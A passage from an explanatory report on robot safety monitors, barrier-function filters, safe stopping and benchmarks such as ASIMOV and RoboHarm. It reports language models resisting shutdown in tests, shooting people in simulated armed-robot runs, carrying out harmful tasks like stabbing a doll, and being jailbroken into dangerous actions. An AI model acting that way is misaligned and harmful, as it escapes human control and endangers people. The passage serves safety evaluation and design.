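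An alarm also counts as early if it comes just as the failure begins, so the scores don't show whether the robot would have had time to stop. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help in choosing a response. For a new task on the real robot, though, its first guess was only 8% better than always naming the most common type.

*ReAP* (2026) also aims to give earlier warning, by predicting the risk of the robot's next action instead of recognising failures that are already visible.

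### Setting the alarm threshold

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be far too high for a monitor that checks often. Suppose a monitor checks 10 times a second and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 0.001} = 100 \text{ seconds}.$$

A one-minute task then has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and an eight-hour day has 288 false alarms on average. The checks aren't independent, though, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so false alarms come in bursts with longer gaps in between. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove the isolated ones but would delay every real alarm by 0.2 seconds.

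Conformal calibration avoids the problem by setting the threshold for whole runs instead of single checks. The developer records $M$ successful runs, notes the highest failure score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share $\delta$ of successful runs, the threshold is the peak in position

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

which is the same ranking rule that KnowNo uses to decide when a planner should ask for help. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 49th peak. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 51, or about 4%. Ten runs, the number that Agia and colleagues had for the chair, are too few for a 5% limit, since the formula asks for the 11th of ten peaks.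 The lowest limit that ten runs can support is 1 in 11, about 9%.

*SAFE* uses a version whose threshold changes during a run, because scores naturally rise and fall as the robot works. This version gives the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee limits only false alarms in successful runs, not missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also depends on the new run coming from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Suppose the peak scores of successful runs in a sunny kitchen follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 13.3 gives 5% false alarms. If the scores rise by 2 in the evening because the images are darker, the same threshold gives about 26%. If failed runs score lower in the evening, the monitor will miss more failures, and nobody will notice until something goes wrong.

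*SAFE* calibrated its monitor on some tasks and tested it on others. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the promised level on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines the possible remedy of including deliberately altered scenes in both training and calibration, which should help with changes the developer anticipated.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate on failed runs, so they can set a minimum for failures detected in time and a maximum for false alarms. If the data can't support both targets, the procedure gives no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of their 14 test runs, depending on the target. When the procedure gave a threshold, the monitor always met both targets on familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. This comparison somewhat favours the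 new method because it leaves out the runs without a threshold, which were probably the difficult ones. But a developer is better off learning before deployment that a monitor can't meet its targets.

Whether people should trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If a share $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor detects a share $\beta$ of failures and raises false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, the probability that an alarm is real is

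$$\frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If a robot fails 4% of the time, as Apollo 2 did in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, and a monitor detects 80% of failures but also raises an alarm on 10% of successful runs, only one alarm in four is real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate minimum values of 58 to 71% for the share of alarms that were real in their own tests, which is possible only because failures there were common. With the same monitor, the share of false alarms rises as the robot becomes more reliable.

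### How far the arm moves before the alarm

An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel about 1 centimetre during the comparison of sampled chunks, 20 centimetres during a 400-millisecond check, and 7 metres during GPT-4o's 14-second reply. If the monitor finishes its check before the chunk begins, as VLA-TuG does, the arm covers no extra distance.

The total delay also includes the wait for new information, which a monitor that reads activations or chunks gets only when the VLA runs. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, each chunk lasted 400 milliseconds, so even a probe that takes a tenth of a millisecond could be 400 milliseconds out of date. With the chunks in *CLIFT*, the delay could reach 1.6 seconds. The separate monitor needed for a running child can be simple, because it can measure the distance to the nearest moving object without recognising that the object is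 a child.

### Errors that the monitor shares with the VLA

If a VLA mistakes a glass bowl for a plastic one, its written plan will mention a plastic bowl, its movements will be smooth, and its activations may look like those of a successful run. Monitors that rely on any of these will probably miss the mistake. A VLA can register information without acting on it, as with the ignored instructions described earlier, so a probe can sometimes detect information that the VLA fails to use, but it can't detect a child whom the camera didn't capture.

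An average detection rate can hide this problem. If misperception causes 10% of failures, a monitor could detect 90% of all failures and still miss every one caused by misperception. Developers should report the detection rate separately for runs in which the VLA misperceived something. They can produce such runs by, for example, covering part of the camera or using objects that look like something else.

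A second camera at a different angle or a thermal sensor can supply information that the VLA's own camera missed. A different vision-language model that looks at the same images helps less, since it may have learned from similar data and may make the same mistake.

### Why people can rarely review in time

*SAFE* suggests that after an alarm the robot could abort the task or a person could take over. A person can take over only if they are already watching. If they need two seconds to look at the video and press a button, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels one metre in that time. VLA-TuG's alarms count as early even if they give no warning time, so a person would often be too late to prevent a spill or collision.

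False alarms take up reviewers' time. In AutoRT, one person supervised up to five robots. If five robots each raised 288 false alarms in an eight-hour day, that person would get one every 20 seconds. If each review took 20 seconds, the alarms would fill the whole day. A reviewer who finds that nearly all of them are false will probably start to dismiss them without looking.

People can help more when a failure develops slowly. Agia and colleagues point out that a robot that has stalled or isn't making progress doesn't need urgent help. A delay of several seconds is acceptable unless the robot is holding something hot.

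## Correcting an unsafe action and stopping safely

An alarm helps only if the robot then does something safer. A moving robot can't simply refuse as a chatbot does, because holding still is also a movement command and is sometimes the wrong one. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that refuses to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed.

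Control engineers use safety filters that correct an unsafe command instead of refusing it. These filters need a measure of how close the robot is to danger and a movement that will keep it safe.

### Capping the approach speed

Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$. It is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

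$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts out safe stays safe. Of all the commands that pass, the filter sends the one closest to what the VLA asked for:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

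Suppose a robot's hand is 0.30 metres from a child who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.10 metres away. Then $h$ is the distance minus 0.10, or 0.20. It falls at exactly the speed $v$ at which the hand approaches. With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second,

$$v \le 2 \times 0.20 = 0.4 \text{ metres per second}.$$

If the VLA outputs 0.8, the filter sends 0.4. At a distance of 0.20 metres the cap is 0.2, and at 0.10 metres it is zero. The filter doesn't change commands that move the hand away from the child.

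If the camera is wrong and the true distance is 0.15 metres, the safe speed is only $2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$ metres per second, but the filter still allows 0.4. If the error stays the same, the hand touches the child about 0.7 seconds later without the filter detecting a violation. The developer could subtract the largest likely error from every reading, which would bring the cap down to the correct 0.1. But the hand would then stop whenever the reading fell to 0.25 metres, too far away to pass anyone a cup. With a more accurate distance sensor, the developer could subtract less, and the hand could safely get close enough to be useful.

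If the child instead walks towards the hand at 1 metre per second, $h$ falls at $v + 1$, and the condition becomes $v \le 0.4 - 1 = -0.6$. The hand then has to back away at 0.6 metres per second or faster, and if the arm can't do that, no command satisfies the condition. The example assumes that the hand can slow from 0.8 to 0.4 metres per second instantly, but braking that suddenly would spill a full pan.

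### Barrier functions on VLAs

*VLSA* describes AEGIS, a filter of this kind that needs no retraining of the VLA. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The software then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and bases $h$ on the distance between them. With $\alpha$ set to 10, AEGIS slows a hand approaching at 0.5 metres per second only in the last 5 centimetres. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond, so the filter can check every command within an action chunk.

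The filter's developers created the SafeLIBERO benchmark, which has 1,600 episodes, to test it. The filter raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 avoided collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%, and raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success rose partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was looking for. These figures aren't comparable with SafeDojo's on the same benchmark, since SafeDojo's VLA avoided collisions in 64% of episodes even before its safety training.

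On the long tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Even a safe correction by the filter sometimes pushes the arm into a position that is rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA then behaves erratically.

*VLSA* includes a proof that the hand will never hit the obstacle, but the robot still collided in 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the software has picked the right obstacle and fully enclosed it. But the software sometimes chose the wrong object, put it in the wrong place or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the hand, so an elbow can still hit something. *VLSA* reports that in two tasks on a real Franka arm, the filter avoided obstacles that the unfiltered arm hit, but it gives no rates.

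A vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so filters like AEGIS typically use one to look for obstacles only once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies obstacles at every step using the VLA's own attention heads, which determine how much one part of the input influences another. One head in the VLA π0.5 concentrates on whichever object the arm is about to approach. The paper's filter, KNOWS, reads that head and treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If the head doesn't clearly favour one object, KNOWS treats all of them as obstacles. The whole process takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

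KNOWS was compared with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. A third level was added to SafeLIBERO, with an obstacle that moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The table averages the results over the four sets of tasks.

| Obstacles | Filter on π0.5 | Collided | Completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | None | 82% | 56% | 16% |
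| | Position set once | 21% | 70% | 59% |
| | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 57% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| | Position set once | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

The filter that never updated was almost useless when the obstacle moved. KNOWS collided with moving obstacles about as often as with stationary ones, which is good evidence for tracking. On stationary scenes it did slightly worse than its competitor, but the competitor had the obstacle's exact position.

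If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the head in KNOWS will probably favour that object too, and the filter will stop protecting it. Park and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, and they describe its barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. Like AEGIS, the filter covers only the hand.

The attention head may also be useful to a monitor. The researchers measured how strongly it focused on the target early in each of 80 long episodes. This measure ranked a random successful episode above a random failed one 89% of the time.

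### States that are already lost

A barrier based on distance alone can react too late, because a robot may be on course for an accident while it is still some way from the obstacle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works out which states the robot can still keep safe. The developer defines a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in any state that counts as a failure. The value of a state $s$ is the worst margin the robot will meet if it does its best from then on:

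$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. When people or objects nearby can move too, engineers can assume that they make the worst possible move at every step. A positive value then means that the robot can stay safe whatever happens next, within the limits the engineers set on those moves.

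For a hand that is braking in front of a stationary obstacle, the value has a simple formula. If $d$ is the distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest braking available, then

$$V = d - 0.10 - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.30 metres away and moving at 0.8 metres per second. If the hand is empty and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 0.08 metres to stop, and $V$ is 0.12. If it holds a full pan and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared without spilling, it needs 0.32 metres, and $V$ is −0.12. In that case, the robot will either spill the pan or come too close.

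A filter based on $V$ lets the VLA act as long as the next state's value is above a small threshold. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses the action with the highest value. This filter works while the robot runs, whereas ShieldVLA uses a related idea in training.

The exact calculation divides every variable into cells and computes $V$ for each combination. With 100 cells per variable, three variables need a million combinations. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need $10^{28}$ combinations. It is also hard to define $\ell$ for a failure such as a spill.

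### Hazards that only a camera can show

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the exact calculation with learned estimates. They wanted a Franka arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a latent world model on recordings of 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. They then labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to detect spills from the model's compressed descriptions of the images. The classifier's score serves as $\ell$. Finally, they estimated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which required no further real spills.

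When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed a side-to-side movement, and allowed a lift by the open end. The researchers also tested the filter on a policy deliberately trained to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. For the badly trained policy, the researchers counted spills but not completed lifts, so it is unknown how often the robot still picked up the bag with the filter on.

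In simulation, they did measure both. They compared their filter with one that estimates the risk of a violation and steps in when that risk exceeds a set limit. They ran each method 50 times on a task where a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
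| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter risk limit prevented few extra accidents and mostly stopped the robot from working. Latent reachability prevented more accidents and interfered less with the robot's work. In one example, it classified the situation as unrecoverable at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. They did not fall until step 28.

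The filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. It worked with Skittles bags in other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had never learned how they move. A developer who trained such a filter on pans of cold water should test it again with thick soup. The researchers also say the method currently has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of $V$ can all be wrong.

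### Recovery for language models

Pandya and colleagues applied the same mathematics to language models that take actions. In their main test, a model steered a simulated car past obstacles. The model received only a written description of the surroundings and chose left, right or straight ahead at each step. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to estimate $V$ from the text and choose a recovery action, and called the result ReGuard.

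When ReGuard did all the steering, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, detecting only 56% of the actions after which its recovery would fail.

The researchers then tested guardrails while other language models drove. One guardrail predicted whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, stopped the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because a simulator can freeze a car just before impact, and it did not raise the success rate. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the alarm often came too late to avoid the crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate because its alarm and recovery were trained together. Late alarms could also be a problem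 for the monitors in the previous section, so a developer should set the alarm threshold according to how much time the robot's fallback needs.

In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, much as a planner can only instruct a VLA. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who ignored anything that didn't sound urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested how well it could put the advice into words. A third test, in online shopping, had only eight starting carts, and ReGuard matched GPT-4o. All the tests were simulated, and the car moved on a flat plane, so the results support the principle of recovery more than they support using this particular guardrail on robots.

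### Stopping without falling or spilling

When no safe command exists, KNOWS tells the hand to stop moving. This is usually acceptable for an arm bolted to a table, and so is cutting the power, because brakes typically lock the joints. Engineers call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop.

A balancing humanoid falls if its power is cut, because it stays upright only while its controller keeps adjusting the motors. It needs a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then removes the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. When someone presses the emergency button on Digit, a humanoid built for warehouses and factories, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

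Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but a fault in the connection to it could make the robot fall, which created new risks. Agility responded by putting a safety controller on board and introducing category 1 stops.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can respond to a person by moving out of the way, standing still or lowering itself to a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the response depends on how close the person is, and that the aim is to keep the robot from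 shutting off abruptly and then needing a restart.

Kneeling reduces the energy that a falling robot can release, which is roughly $mgh$, its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For a 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 1 metre up, that is about 690 joules. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 metres reduces it to about 275 joules. But the robot must detect the person early enough to finish kneeling, and the reports on Digit 5 don't say how long kneeling takes. Customers don't get early access until the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the response works in ordinary use.

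A robot with a full pan has a different problem. While the pan slows down at a rate $a$, the surface of the liquid tilts by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}.$$

In a pan 20 centimetres across, braking at 1 metre per second squared raises the liquid at the front edge by about 1 centimetre, ignoring sloshing. Braking at 10 metres per second squared raises it by about 10 centimetres, higher than the rim of most pans. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 12.5 centimetres to stop at the gentler rate and 1.25 centimetres at the harder one. If a child is 5 centimetres away, the robot must either hit the child or spill the pan, so the filter should have slowed the robot much earlier.

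After a gentle stop, the robot is still holding a hot pan. The gripper may open if it loses power, and if it stays closed, someone has to take the pan out of it. The stop is complete only when the pan is on a stable surface out of the child's reach. The planner could choose that surface before the robot lifts the pan, and conventional motion software could move the pan there if something goes wrong, as long as the path is still clear.

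### Keeping the stop independent

Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the command to stop a robot must not pass through its planner or VLA, where the model could ignore, delay or alter it. An independent stop also works if the model has crashed. The emergency button and the sensors that detect people should connect directly to a separate safety controller, and the model should not be able to switch that controller off or restart the robot after a stop.

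Hardware for this is now on sale. NVIDIA has extended Halos, its safety system for self-driving cars, to robots. Its IGX Thor computer runs large AI models and also contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, physically isolated from the main processor. If the main processor overheats or freezes, the island can still act. Developers can also run AI applications and safety functions in separate, isolated virtual machines on the main computer. Agility is building both IGX Thor and the Halos software into Digit's system for detecting people. The island's safety rating applies to the hardware, not to the robot that contains it.

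Separate hardware protects against a failed chip, but not against a failure to detect a person. If the island relies on an AI model to detect people nearby, and the model misses a child behind the counter, nothing triggers the island to stop the robot. NVIDIA offers a design that partly addresses this by adding fixed cameras around a worksite to the robot's own. A camera on the kitchen ceiling could see behind the counter. Developers could also wire a simple distance sensor, like the one suggested earlier for the running child, directly to the island.

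A safety controller is harder to make fully independent on a humanoid than on an arm. It can cut an arm's power without help from other software, but a humanoid relies on its balance controller to keep it from falling as it stops. On some robots, such as the G1 in *CLIFT*, that controller is itself a neural network. The safety controller can send a stop command and cut the power if the robot hasn't stopped after a fixed time, but by then a fall may be the least bad outcome left. Developers should therefore test the balance controller's stopping routine separately from the VLA, including with a load in the robot's hands and mid-step.

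## Testing safety in simulation and on real robots

After giving a household robot safety rules, a filter and an emergency stop, a developer still has to find out how often the robot hurts someone. Testing normally starts with cheap, harmless methods and moves towards slow, risky ones, so that developers find most faults before a real robot arm moves.

| Stage | What the developer does | What it can show | What it can't show |
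|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about scenes | Gives the planner text, images or video and asks what is dangerous | Whether the planner recognises the hazard | Whether it would act on that knowledge |
| Plans | Gives the planner a task and checks the steps it proposes | Whether it refuses, asks or plans around the hazard | How the VLA would carry out a safe step |
| Simulated runs | Lets the whole system act in a virtual room | How errors build up, including in accidents too dangerous to stage | Failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
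| Staged hardware trials | Runs the real robot with dummies and harmless props | The effects of real contact, friction, delays and camera noise | How real people behave, and very rare failures |
| Supervised use | Gives the robot real work while a person stands ready to stop it | Which situations come up, and how often | What would have happened without the supervisor |

Failing an early stage is strong evidence of a problem, since a planner that doesn't know a pan is hot will carry it safely only by luck. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because each later stage adds new ways to fail.

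### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind has published the best-known tests for the early stages. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark used to compare robot constitutions. The researchers used Google's generative models to turn injury reports from US emergency departments and a list of robots' physical limits into scenarios, images and videos. People then supplied the correct answers.

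| Part | Material | How it is scored | Results for 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios, each with a proposed action | Correct answers about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the best scored 74% on the effect of the action |
| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Correct answers about the risk, and the error in naming the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
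| Constraints | 164 images, each with a rule such as a weight limit | Share of cases in which the model points at an object that the rule forbids | Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% |

The models were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it. The 74% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the proposed action left the risk unchanged in 121 of the 319 scenarios, so a model that always gave that answer would score 38%. Only 41 of the actions made an injury more likely, and a robot most needs to recognise those.

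Accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percentage points lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1, and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Even Gemini's average timing error of 0.75 seconds would be serious in a kitchen, since the gap to the running child in the earlier example would shrink by 1.1 metres in that time. The models also judged finished clips, but a robot has to decide before it knows how the scene will end.

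The researchers discarded scenarios on which their human raters disagreed. This makes the scoring more reliable but removes many of the ambiguous situations in which a planner should ask for help. The constraint score can also mislead, because a model that points at nothing never breaks a rule. Jindal and colleagues checked for this by measuring pointing accuracy when they trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 similar examples. The model's violation rate fell below that of every major model they tested, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly. But they made the training examples with the same process as the test, so part of the gain may not extend to photographs of real kitchens.

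Newer models do much better on related tests. The table gives Google DeepMind's figures from July 2026.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The company's previous robot planner, ER 1.6, did far worse than the two general-purpose models, so specialising a model for robots doesn't automatically make it safer. ER 2 still gets about one in 14 proximity questions wrong. Google reports that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature.

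ASIMOV-Agentic, released with ER 2, tests plans instead of answers to questions. A planner directs a VLA through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Parada says the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. It also covers monitoring the surroundings. The launch posts give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety report. Any score should be reported with the rate of unnecessary questions, since a planner that always asks for help would otherwise look perfect.

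ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November 2026, tests whether a planner can be talked into a dangerous action. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports 1,500 prompts and safe rates of 98.8% with Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% with ER 2. Infobae gives 99.5% and 82% for the same two models. Both outlets attribute their figures to the company, and neither explains why the two reports differ. The gap is too large to be chance if all four figures cover the full set, but they may refer to different subsets or scoring rules. In both reports, Argon resists much better than ER 2. Even at 98.8%, though, Argon would fail on about 18 of 1,500 prompts, and someone determined to misuse a robot can try more than once.

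Google DeepMind writes these tests, scores them and decides which results to announce. Its models also generated much of the material in ASIMOV-2.0, which could favour Gemini, although nobody has shown that it does. Some announced results are hard to interpret. For example, Infobae reports that safe task completion with Gemini Robotics 2.5 rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but doesn't give the starting rates.

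To its credit, the company published the poor score for ER 1.6 and released the benchmarks. Outside researchers could rerun them on the same models and add scenarios that the company has never seen. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports on a university test of language models in everyday situations, such as helping someone in a kitchen. The researchers call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

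### Simulated runs and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator allows tests that would be unethical or impossible with people. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put language models in charge of an armed delivery robot in simulation. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. These runs test a model's judgement in choosing between tools, so they don't show how well it would control a moving arm.

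The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and on hardware. It affects movement especially, because simulators have to simplify contact. To hold a mug of mass $m$ between two fingers, a gripper has to press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between finger and mug. For a 400-gram mug with friction of 0.6, that is 3.3 newtons. If the real mug is wet and the friction is only 0.3, the gripper needs 6.5 newtons. A VLA that has learned to press with 5 newtons will hold the mug in every simulated run and drop it in every real one. A million more simulated runs wouldn't reveal the fault. Varying the friction from run to run would, but only if the developer's range includes the wet mug.

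Simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. In Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when a person operated the robot at its direction, 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot, and 42.9% when it directed a VLA in simulation. The simulation score may be lower partly because VLAs learn mostly from real camera images, which differ from simulated ones. A lower score in simulation doesn't provide a safety margin if the VLA fails differently in the two settings. For example, a robot that freezes in simulation may never get far enough to spill the pan, so the test would miss that hazard.

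Results in simulation and on real robots can also differ for tasks that involve people. *LEASH* (2026) reports tests of current language models controlling robot arms. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. On a physical robot, both models, as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, failed to safely complete either of two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. In many of the trials, the robot never began the required movement. A developer relying on the simulated results would have misjudged both the risk and the usefulness of these robots.

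The practical remedy is to run the same sample of scenes in simulation and on the real robot, then compare the results scene by scene, because equal averages can hide differences. If the robot spills in 10 of 50 simulated scenes and 10 of 50 real ones, but not in the same scenes, the simulator matches the real spill rate without reproducing the conditions that cause spills.

### Staged trials on real arms

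Robocurve, a company that builds open benchmarks for robots, tested on real hardware whether robots would carry out harmful instructions. Its RoboHarm trials, published in September 2026, used a pair of robot arms and five tasks that a safe robot should refuse, including stabbing a baby doll, heating a pressurised can and putting a screwdriver into a toaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra received camera images and sent arm positions through tool calls. Robocurve also tested MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the research institute Ai2. It ran each of the three models on each task 20 times.

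ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reports that every scene also contained a harmless object, so the robot always had a safe alternative. Human reviewers sorted each trial into one of five categories based on the video and transcript, from a refusal for safety reasons to a completed harmful act.

| Model | Trials | Refused for safety | Attempted | Completed |
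|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

All 20 of Fable's refusals came on the doll task. Astra completed that task in 17 trials, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. Tom's Hardware notes that the doll task had both the only instruction that named a violent act and the only human-like target, so the trials can't show which of the two made Fable refuse. Repeating the task with the same doll but a neutral instruction would separate the two possible causes.

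Clumsiness prevented more harm than caution did. Fable completed the toaster task in only 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7, although neither refused it. MolmoAct2 was safer only because it could do very little. It had completed none of the 100 trials in Robocurve's earlier test of harmless desk tasks. This protection will disappear as robots become more skilful, so developers should report attempts as well as completions. Twenty-five trials ended because an arm overheated. The reviewers counted 22 of those as failed attempts, but leaving them out changes the completion rates by only about two percentage points.

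Two news outlets report further figures from Robocurve, but neither gives a sample size. Știrile ProTV reports that robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Mehr News Agency gives the same percentages, but describes them as the share of tests in which robots could be persuaded to do dangerous tasks. The 27% doesn't match the RoboHarm results above, in which 33% of trials ended in a completed harmful act and 83% in an attempt. The figures may come from a different set of trials, since Mehr also mentions Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not one of the three models in the September trials. That model refused to stab the doll but put a can on a burner and a tool in a toaster, much as Fable did.

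The effect of blurring is worth replicating properly. A rise from 27% to 88% would be hard to explain by chance even with only 20 trials per condition, and steam, darkness or a greasy lens could blur the images in an ordinary kitchen. A developer should therefore repeat staged trials with degraded images and check whether the robot slows down or asks for help when its view gets worse.

Compliance with some safety rules can be scored without human judgement. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a test with a Unitree G1 humanoid on a green mat that marks the edge of its permitted area. A positioning system tracks the robot up to 100 times a second, so software can determine whether it left the mat. Four language models receive the same safety documents, tools and prompts, which makes it easier to attribute differences in behaviour to the models. All four are small or older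 models, so their scores would be weak evidence of how the current leading models perform.

### Recognising a hazard and acting safely

The ASIMOV and RoboHarm results suggest that a model can identify a hazard but fail to avoid it when it acts. In 2025, leading models named the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios, yet every model tested pointed at forbidden objects in more than a third of the image cases. In 2026, Fable refused to stab a doll but tried to heat a pressurised can. These were different models on different tests, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the gap between identifying hazards and avoiding them.

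To measure it, a developer could run the same model twice on the same scene. In one run, the model answers a question about whether the task is dangerous. In the other, it receives the task as an ordinary instruction and controls the robot. Each combination of results needs a different response.

| Answer to the question | Behaviour on the robot | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the hazard | Acts safely | None in this scene |
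| Recognises the hazard | Goes ahead | Doesn't check for danger before acting |
| Misses the hazard | Goes ahead | Lacks knowledge or misperceives the scene |
| Misses the hazard | Avoids harm | Luck, inability or general caution |

If the model recognises the hazard but goes ahead, the developer could add a separate safety check before each step. If the model misses the hazard even when asked about it, that check will probably miss it too, so the robot needs better sensors or training.

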